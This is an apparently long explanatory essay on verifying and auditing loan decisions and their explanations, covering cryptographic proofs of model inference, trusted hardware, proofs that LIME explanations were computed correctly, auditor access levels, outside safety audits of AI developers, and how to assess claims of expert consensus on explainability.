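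This kind of reference identifies the evidence but doesn't preserve it, so the lender would still need a contract that requires the supplier to keep each version for as long as customers can bring complaints, to rerun a disputed file with changes that the customer or a regulator chooses, and to let an outside auditor check the results. A small lender may have little power to demand these terms from a large AI company. If it can't get them, it should use a model it can store itself, at least for decisions that people are entitled to have explained.

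## Proofs and outside audits as a check on decisions and explanations

An investigator needs the lender's model to rerun a disputed decision, but the lender may withhold it as a trade secret. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) proposes that an institution use cryptography to show that it treats cases consistently without revealing how it decides them. The paper calls this standard procedural regularity, which a summary in The Living Library defines as making decisions "under an announced set of rules consistently applied in each case".

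A lender that keeps its scoring model secret can publish a commitment, a number that fixes the model without revealing it. With each decision, the lender provides a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the applicant that the committed model produced her score from her data and reveals nothing else about the model. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, the abstract of a talk on the method, describes logs of such proofs that let the public check that the same policy governed every decision.

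Procedural regularity is a modest standard. A lender that consistently refused everyone from one town would meet it.

### Proving a refusal without revealing the rule

A toy version for the two lenders shows how this works. Both formulas fit one general form, with the score in tenths:

10 × score = w₀ + w₁·D + w₂·H + w₃·D·H

Lender A's four weights are 1, 0, 0 and 8. Lender B's are 1, 8, 8 and −8, which gives the same scores as its formula with max(D, H). Suppose everyone knows the general form but only the lender knows its weights. For each weight w, the lender picks a secret random number r and publishes

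C = the remainder when 2^w · 3^r is divided by 23

| Weight | A's value | A's random number | B's value | B's random number | Published by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₀ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| w₁ | 0 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 13 |
| w₂ | 0 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| w₃ | 8 | 6 | −8 | 8 | 2 |

(The remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so −8 counts as 3.) With these random numbers, two different sets of weights lead to the same four published numbers, so nobody can work out the weights from them.

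Our applicant has D = 1 and H = 1, so her score is the sum of all four weights. Multiplying the published numbers adds up the hidden exponents. She calculates 18 × 13 × 4 × 2 = 1,872, which leaves a remainder of 9. The lender then reveals her score in tenths, 9, and the total of its random numbers, 16. She confirms that 2⁹ × 3¹⁶ also leaves a remainder of 9. She now knows that her score of 0.9 came from the committed weights, and she has learned only their sum, which she could already tell from her score.

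With such small numbers, a dishonest lender could easily find a false score and total that pass the check. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody could find such a pair in practice. The toy example also relies on the score being a weighted sum of the secrets. A neural network multiplies and compares intermediate results, so proofs about it are much more elaborate, but they give the applicant the same kind of assurance.

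Every applicant must see the same published numbers, or the lender could commit to a different model for each person. The applicant also has to check the inputs, because a lender that recorded her debt wrongly can still produce a valid proof that its model refuses people with high debt.

### How large a model a firm can prove

The computation needed for a proof is trivial for a short scoring formula but has been the main obstacle for language models. Qu, Sun and colleagues reported in *zkGPT* (2025) that they had proved a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a proving time of 388 seconds for another system, zkLLM, on a model with seven billion weights. *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 review, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and judged the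 computation required to be orders of magnitude too high for the largest models.

Two systems from November 2026 have changed the situation. Anthropic announced FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a system for models with openly available weights. The table uses Solberg's comparison, except for FlashProve's running cost, which comes from *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026). A token is a word or word fragment.

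| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400.7 billion weights, 16.15 billion in use for each token | About 32 billion weights |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Time to prove, compared with running the model | 71 to 93 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Covers random choices between words | No | Yes |

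The published figures for computing time and expense use different baselines, so they give only a rough comparison. These methods would be too slow and expensive for a chatbot that answers millions of people a day, but loan decisions are rarer and matter more. Sable needs 92.5 seconds and about 6.4 cents of computing for 4,096 tokens, enough for a file of several pages. *Maverick* (2026), which presents a rival method, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt, and that the recipient needs about 21 seconds to check the proof. FlashProve proves only that one token by default. That could be enough for the fourth lender, whose language model ends its paragraph with "refuse", if the file and the paragraph together fit into 1,024 tokens.

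Solberg calculates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a model's weights, so a lender with a secret model couldn't use Sable for long. Solberg recommends Sable for auditors of open models.

Both systems also prove results for a slightly different version of the model from the one most firms run. Ordinary language models calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding varies with the hardware and with how many requests the computer handles at once. The proofs need exact arithmetic, so they cover a whole-number version of the model. On a standard test text, Sable's version of its main model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. If the fourth lender made its decision with the original but proved the whole-number version, the proof might cover a model that would have approved our applicant. To avoid this, the lender would have to make its real decisions with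 the whole-number version.

Song tries to avoid this by proving randomly chosen parts of the computation as the firm actually ran it, but this gives a weaker guarantee. With the default settings, a firm could skip just under half of the computational work and still pass. Song designed the method to catch firms that save money by substituting a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small changes to the output. In lending, the change an applicant cares about, from "approve" to "refuse", is small in that sense.

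### Trusted hardware

A firm can instead run the model on a chip with a protected area that the firm can't tamper with. The chip computes a hash of the program and model in that area and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compare the hash with the one the firm published. The model runs at close to normal speed and uses its usual arithmetic.

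The applicant then has to trust the chip maker. Song warns that somebody might steal the chip maker's keys, the chip's built-in software might have a flaw, or secrets might leak through side channels such as timing. A cryptographic proof does not depend on the chip's security, and Solberg points out that anyone can check one at any later time without the weights.

For a large language model, trusted hardware is currently more practical than a proof, but a lender with a small scoring model has little reason to settle for it. Either is better than a receipt that the lender signs itself, because the lender's honesty is in doubt.

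### Proving that an explanation was computed correctly

A bank could prove that a decision came from the model it committed to and still send a false explanation. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that a bank has an incentive to give refused applicants an explanation they can't contest. It might run LIME on a different model from the one that made the decision, or choose settings that make a discriminatory decision look harmless. Their system requires the bank to prove that it ran LIME properly on the committed model.

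The bank first commits to the model's weights. It also fixes LIME's settings, such as the width of the neighbourhood, by committing to them or publishing them. Each applicant then receives a decision, an explanation and a proof, which covers four steps:

- **The altered copies.** LIME makes these at random, and a bank that controlled the randomness could pick convenient ones. The bank therefore commits to one random number in advance, the applicant supplies another, and their sum determines the copies.
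- **The distance weights.** LIME's exponential formula is awkward to prove, so the proof compares each value with a table.
- **The model's outputs.** The bank proves what the committed model returns for each copy.
- **The fit.** Repeating LIME's search for the best weighted sum inside the proof would be slow. The bank only has to show that its answer is close to the best.

The last step uses a general fact about problems of this kind. Let l(w) be the quantity LIME tries to minimise, which combines the errors of the weighted sum w with a penalty for large coefficients. A related "dual" problem supplies a number g that no possible w can get below. If w* is the best answer, then

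l(w) − l(w*) ≤ l(w) − g

so if the right-hand side is tiny, w is almost as good as w*, and nobody has to find w* to check it.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on two credit datasets and one income dataset, with small neural networks (two layers of 16 units) and 300 altered copies per explanation. They also tried BorderLIME, a variant that first looks for a nearby point where the decision changes and explains the model there.

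| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

Across all the tested versions of standard LIME, the proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. These times are practical for a loan decision, though lenders' real models can be far larger than those tested.

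A correctly computed explanation can still be unfaithful. Lender B could run LIME with a very narrow neighbourhood, get misleading near-zero coefficients, and prove that it computed them correctly. A dishonest lender could also commit to one of the models built to fool LIME, and every proof would still be valid. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop a bank from training a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations. They say that preventing this would require a proof of how the bank trained the model.

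The explanation can also be uninformative. If all four kinds of applicant were weighted equally, both lenders would prove the same coefficients, 0.4 and 0.4.

Our applicant would learn more if the lender proved a counterfactual. In the toy scheme, someone with low debt and a short history scores w₀ + w₂, so she multiplies the published numbers for those two weights: 18 × 4 = 72, which leaves a remainder of 3. Lender A reveals a score of 1 and a random total of 5, and 2¹ · 3⁵ leaves 3. Lender B reveals a score of 9 and a random total of 4, and 2⁹ · 3⁴ also leaves 3. Each proof is valid for the lender that gives it, so she knows that clearing her debt is enough at A (a score of 0.1) but not at B (0.9). The lender has to prove only one extra run of its model, while ExpProof has to prove 300 and the fit as well. It seems odd to certify LIME when a proof that takes less computation would answer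 the applicant's question.

### What auditors can do with different kinds of access

Proofs can show that a lender followed its own procedure, but someone still has to judge whether the procedure is good. How well an auditor can judge this depends on what the lender lets her use.

| Access | What she can do | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submit altered applications, compare groups, test a counterfactual | A rule that affects only a combination she never tries |
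| The model's internals | Search systematically for inputs that change the decision, suppress internal parts, retrain a copy to see what it can be made to do | Errors in the records the lender trained it on |
| Records, such as training data, code, approvals and past decisions | Find wrong data, see which models the lender rejected, check how staff use the scores | Behaviour that the documents describe wrongly |

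An auditor who can only send queries can miss a combination of inputs that leads to refusal, just as an applicant with 50 test queries can. Suppose a decision tree refuses people who have a particular employer and live in a particular postcode. An auditor who can read the tree will find that branch, but one limited to queries has to guess that employer and postcode together.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit requires more than the ability to query the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access as the minimum an audit needs, because it works for any kind of model, carries less risk for the developer than stronger access, and shows how the system itself behaves rather than how someone describes it. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more.

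The two positions are compatible, since something can be necessary without being enough. But queries show how the system behaves in practice only if the lender runs the same model for the auditor as for its customers. The auditor can check this by demanding that each answer come with a proof based on the commitment the lender has published to everyone.

### Why explanations are hard to audit from outside

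Some would-be auditors can't query the model. A consumer group, for example, might have only letters collected from a lender's customers, each with the person's data, the decision and an explanation. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculated how many letters such a group would need to check whether the explanations match the model.

They treat an explanation as a region R around the applicant, together with a simple rule g that is supposed to agree with the model f inside it. An anchor fits this description directly, and LIME does so approximately. The error of one explanation is

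local loss = Pr( g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R )

where x′ is a person drawn at random from the population. The auditor sets a limit for this error and tries to estimate how many explanations exceed it.

Anyone checking an explanation's claim about a group of applicants has to see decisions about other people in that group. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, lender A's anchor ("high debt and short history") covers a quarter of them, so 1,000 letters should include about 250 relevant decisions. If an explanation covers only one person in a million, the same 1,000 letters will almost certainly include nobody it covers except the person who received it, so the lender could have made it up without being caught.

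Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor can't, in general, overcome the problem of small regions by combining faint evidence from many of them. They construct cases in which she learns nothing from a handful of decisions in a region about whether its explanation is accurate. The number of decisions she needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. With fewer, her estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time for some models and explanations. They also prove that an auditor can succeed when the regions are reasonably large.

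The region an explanation covers can shrink very fast as the number of inputs rises. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different decision from the other two. A linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either covers a large region and is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in it, or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is less than one person in a billion.

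Loan data may be easier to audit than this example, since Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think anchors can be auditable for tables with few inputs. They are most pessimistic about images. Their results don't cover SHAP, because a SHAP value has no obvious region. They also stress that an explanation can pass the audit and still be untrustworthy, since it could match the model locally but mislead people in some other way.

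They conclude that collectives of users can never audit explanations in such settings and that a third party needs more access to the model. An auditor who can send queries already has a large advantage over the consumer group, because she can create files inside the region instead of waiting for real people to fall within it. ExpProof instead lets an applicant check her own proof without seeing anyone else's letter.

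### What an audit of many decisions shows

Auditors more often examine a model's behaviour across many cases. Suppose a lender has refused 200 of 1,000 creditworthy applicants from Ashford and 100 of 1,000 from Barton. (The auditor might judge creditworthiness by whether people repaid loans they got elsewhere.) The refusal rates differ by 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the lender had instead refused four of 20 such applicants from Ashford and two of 20 from Barton, chance would be a likely explanation.

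The audit shows that the lender treats creditworthy people from Ashford worse, which is reason enough for a regulator to step in. It doesn't show why the lender does so. The model might use the town itself, or something more common in Ashford, such as short credit histories. To find out, the auditor could rerun the 200 Ashford refusals with a Barton address. If 80 of them become approvals, she knows that the address determined those 80 refusals and that something else caused the other 120.

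If our applicant lives in Ashford, she might be one of the 80 or one of the other 120. The 40% figure is useful evidence for a complaint, but only rerunning her own file will show which group she is in. Similarly, a lender's overall error rate can't show whether her refusal was a mistake.

A clean audit also doesn't show that the lender was right to refuse her. The lender could have refused creditworthy people from both towns at the same rate and still mistaken her repaid loan for a current debt.

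### Outside audits of the largest AI developers

The companies that build the most capable models are about to face outside audits too. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Officials from his AI task force and the companies met on 3 December and agreed on the first deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

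*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 31 December 2026, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. A Chinese financial news report, *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (中财网, 2026), adds that a roadmap of technical safety controls, covering areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, is due by the same date. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are to follow by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that reviews by company boards are also due in January.

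Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), notes that the accord is nonbinding, and Faisal reports that it has no penalties for missing a date. The companies will also hire their own auditors, which gives an auditor who wants to keep the contract a reason to be lenient. Outsiders can judge the results more easily if each auditor publishes the criteria it applied and says whether it had queries, internal access or records.

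These audits cover a model's safety and the company's controls over it, not the reasons for individual decisions. An auditor could confirm that a model refuses to help people build biological weapons without learning anything about how it treats a short credit history. If the fourth lender buys its language model from one of the six, it will still have to do its own testing on loan files.

The lender also needs to know that it is using the model the auditor examined. Anthropic suggests that proofs like FlashProve's could help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development, and the same technique would work here. The developer would commit to the audited model and prove that each answer the lender receives came from it.

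## Weighing claims that experts agree

A lender can say that experts approve of its explanations instead of defending the explanations itself. Suppose lender B answers our applicant's complaint by writing that 90% of experts support its approach. Before giving this any weight, she should find out whom the lender asked, how it chose them, what they agreed to, and what the dissenters said.

Suppose lender B wrote to 200 specialists who had spoken at its own events. Twenty replied, and 18 of them agreed that "clear explanations are valuable in lending". B can correctly say that 90% of those who replied agreed, but it doesn't know what the other 180 think, and it chose all 200 from people it already knew. Almost anyone would also agree with that statement, which doesn't mention B's notice.

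One of the two dissenters wrote that applicants would take the notice as advice to pay off their debts, which wouldn't get them a loan at B. Anyone with B's formula can confirm this, so the objection should count for more than the 18 endorsements, but readers who see only the percentage won't learn of it.

### Agreement that important decisions should be explainable

Much of the evidence for this claim comes from counts of what ethics guidelines contain. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, collected 84 documents and found transparency in 73, more than any other principle. But they counted a document under transparency if it mentioned explainability, interpretability, communication or disclosure. The 73 could therefore include guidelines from a company that promised only to tell customers when it was using AI. Two other reviews,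 *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) and *Ethics of AI* (2021), counted explainability separately and found it much less often.

| Review | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | Transparency, including explainability and disclosure | 73 of 84 guidelines |
| *The Ethics of AI Ethics* | Explainability or interpretability | 10 of just over 20 guidelines |
| *Ethics of AI* | Explainability | 8 of 27 studies |

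The reviews covered different documents, so the broader category may not account for the whole difference.

Counting documents also doesn't show how many experts agree. The 84 documents include three successive reports from the AI Now Institute and two versions of one document from the engineering association IEEE. The United States and Britain produced 34 of them, and no African or South American country produced any. No principle appeared in all 84, and one guideline says AI should meet public expectations instead of being understandable. Jobin and colleagues stress that the documents differ on what the principles mean and how to put them into practice.

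The FUTURE-AI guideline for medicine comes closer to a real test of expert opinion. Over two years, 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on 30 recommendations (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025, *FUTURE-AI*). They used a modified Delphi process, in which experts vote and comment over several rounds while the organisers revise the text. In the final vote, fewer than 5%, or at most five people, disagreed with any recommendation.

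The experts agreed to something narrower than the claim. They recommended that developers establish with users and specialists whether a tool needs to be explainable and, if so, what the explanations are for. In the guideline's examples, explanation is critical for a diagnosis but unnecessary for software that only marks out regions of an image.

The process also made agreement more likely. Before most of the panel joined, the organisers settled on six principles, including explainability, by grouping requirements that earlier papers and guidelines often cited. Guidelines often borrow from one another like this, so a new one that lists explainability adds less support than it seems to. After 72 members had voted on 55 draft recommendations, the organisers dropped those that attracted considerable criticism. This is a sensible way to write a guideline, but it means the final vote covered only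 the remaining recommendations.

The panel was reasonably broad by the end. The work began with small groups from five European medical imaging projects, and the organisers later recruited people from missing disciplines and regions, including 44 who had not taken part in the early rounds. They also reported some of the disputes. For example, the panel rejected a proposal that third parties should carry out clinical evaluations as impractical on a large scale.

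NIST, the American standards institute, consulted the public instead of holding a vote. After a workshop and a comment period, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out these principles:

- **Explanation.** The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful.** The intended recipients can understand them.
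- **Explanation accuracy.** They correctly reflect how the system produced the output or how its process works.
- **Knowledge limits.** The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

Phillips and colleagues accept that some AI systems may not need explanations. They propose their principles only for systems that are meant or required to be explainable, so anyone who cites the principles to show that loan decisions should be explainable is assuming the conclusion.

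NIST did record dissent well, because it promised to publish every comment unedited. One commenter, Stephen Kwan of San José State University, objected that the draft covered a system's output but did not say whether an explanation should cover its input. Our applicant has reason to agree with him, since a wrong entry in her file would be her simplest ground for a challenge. The final principles still refer only to outputs and processes, although the definition of a process now includes information about data.

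All this is good evidence of wide agreement that people who build AI systems should consider whether to make them explainable, but weak evidence that experts think every consequential decision needs an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg deny that people generally have a right to one, and Alex London rejects the demand for explanations in much of medicine. A borrower refused a loan in the EU doesn't have to settle this disagreement, because the law gives her a right to an explanation.

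### The missing definition

If experts agreed on what an explanation is, their papers should show it. In *Position*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argue that researchers have been inventing methods without first deciding what the methods should achieve. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading conferences. It classified 77% as mainly proposing a new method and 11% as containing a formal definition of interpretability or explainability.

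The researchers compared 25 of the model's answers with their own and agreed with 22, an error rate of 12%. If the model made mistakes at that rate on every question, whether the right answer was yes or no, it would report definitions in 12% of papers even if none contained any. So the true figure behind the 11% could be near zero, though the model could also have missed some definitions. The 77% is more reliable, since the same error rate would put the true figure at about 86%.

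The sample doesn't quite match the argument, either. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticise post-hoc methods, but the model classified only a quarter of the papers as primarily about post-hoc explanations of black boxes, and half as primarily about models that are interpretable by design. A field can also lack a general definition while some of its methods have precise aims. The same researchers praise work on counterfactuals for its precise aim.

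They also consider the objection that agreement will emerge as researchers build more explanation methods, just as the theory of deep learning has followed its practical success. They reply that deep learning had benchmarks on which everyone could see improvement, while explanation research has no comparable measure of progress. That seems right, because different tests of faithfulness can rank different explanations first.

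Interviews give a more detailed picture of a much smaller group. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) contacted 94 people with experience of explaining language-processing systems and interviewed 15, most of them from industry. Ten of the 15 took "interpretability" to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. Seven of the 15 said that "interpretability" and "explainability" were interchangeable, so at least two people must have given "interpretability" this technical meaning and still treated the two words as interchangeable.

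The researchers found the 15 interviewees through existing contacts, referrals and online searches rather than by random sampling, interviewed all of them in English, and warn against generalising to other fields. Even in a random sample, ten out of 15 would be compatible with anything from about 42% to 85% of the profession. The interviewees agreed more on substance than on vocabulary, as they commonly wanted explanations to be faithful to the model and easy to understand.

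*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles, likewise reports that researchers use the related terms interchangeably and lack a unified definition they could apply in practice.

Phillips and colleagues give an official definition of an explanation as anything that supports, or gives reasons for, what a system produced or how it works. The definition is deliberately broad and includes explanations that are wrong, uninformative or impossible to follow. The clerk who told our applicant only that her score was above 0.5 gave her an explanation by this definition. People can easily agree on a definition this broad, but it doesn't help them tell a good explanation from a bad one.

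### Popular methods and proven ones

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc methods. The answers seem to give mixed support to another claim a lender might make instead, that experts know which methods work, whatever they call them. Fifteen people (44.1%) said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation, yet 26 (76.5%) said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. These groups add up to 41, so at least seven of the 34 people found a method helpful without knowing how to check its explanations.

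Those seven may have been right. If an explanation leads a developer to a bug, she has good evidence that it was useful, even if she never measured its faithfulness. But the survey recorded what people thought of their own projects, and most of those projects were very different from explaining a decision in a refusal letter. Common goals were to understand patterns in data, debug a model and increase trust. Only three people mentioned complying with regulations, and ten said their explanations were meant for non-experts. Increasing trust is also a doubtful measure of success, since a misleading explanation can increase trust too.

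The sample has other limits. Of the 34 people, 24 worked in universities and six in industry, so "practitioners" is a loose description of the group. Even a random sample this small would give the 44.1% a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. They also cite earlier work in which data scientists were enthusiastic about explanation tools that they misunderstood.

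In contrast, 11 of the 15 people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed said the methods they themselves used were insufficient for their goals. The two results are compatible because a method can be helpful but still insufficient.

The survey also shows why popularity is poor evidence of quality. When asked why they had picked a particular method, 18 people said it was easy to use or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and only ten mentioned rigorous research behind it. When a lender calls SHAP the industry standard, that status may mainly reflect firms copying one another's choices.

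The FUTURE-AI panel did not endorse a specific method, though it would have been well placed to do so if its members had agreed on one. Recommendations that named specific methods were prominent among those the organisers dropped. Lekadir and colleagues left the choice to each development team, reasoning that the best method depends on the use and that some recommendations have no clear standard yet.

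So there is no sign of a consensus that LIME, SHAP or any other method meets the standard in general. Narrower claims can still be settled without expert agreement. For example, anyone who can rerun lender A's model can confirm that low debt would have been enough, even if many experts dislike counterfactuals.

### Who says that records solve the problem

A company that sells audit software has an interest in claiming that its records make a black box accountable. Interests may also influence which remedies people propose. Jobin and colleagues found that proposals for audits as a route to transparency came mainly from data protection offices and non-profit organisations, while proposals for technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. Either group could be right, but a remedy deserves more confidence when people who gain nothing from it have tested it.

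Researchers who design verifiable records tend to make modest claims for them. Ojewale and colleagues say outright that their audit trails don't supply causal explanations, and Yadav and colleagues admit that a bank could prove a misleading explanation correct. Anthropic, which sells AI models, has proposed its proofs for checking compliance, not for explaining decisions. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, academics made one of the boldest claims, that a recorder would show exactly why a robot had gone wrong, but they were predicting what a proposed device would do, not reporting the result of a trial.

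The FUTURE-AI experts put logging and auditing under a principle called traceability, separate from explainability. For tools in clinical use, they "highly recommended" a logging system but only "recommended" evaluating explanations with users. They also gave the higher rating to deciding, at the design stage, whether a tool needs explanations, which would be pointless if a log could replace them. A vendor who quoted only the first two ratings as proof that experts prefer logs would be leaving out the third.

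A vendor could find better support in NIST's broad definition. Phillips and colleagues count evidence about a system's process as an explanation, and they count documentation about the system as part of that process. By that definition, both lenders' logs already contain explanations. But they also call for explanations to be accurate and for recipients to understand them, and our applicant would learn nothing from either log about why she scored 0.9.

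She or her adviser can test the claim by giving the vendor both lenders' log entries for her refusal and asking which lender would have approved the loan if she had cleared her debt. The vendor won't be able to answer unless the product can also rerun each lender's model.
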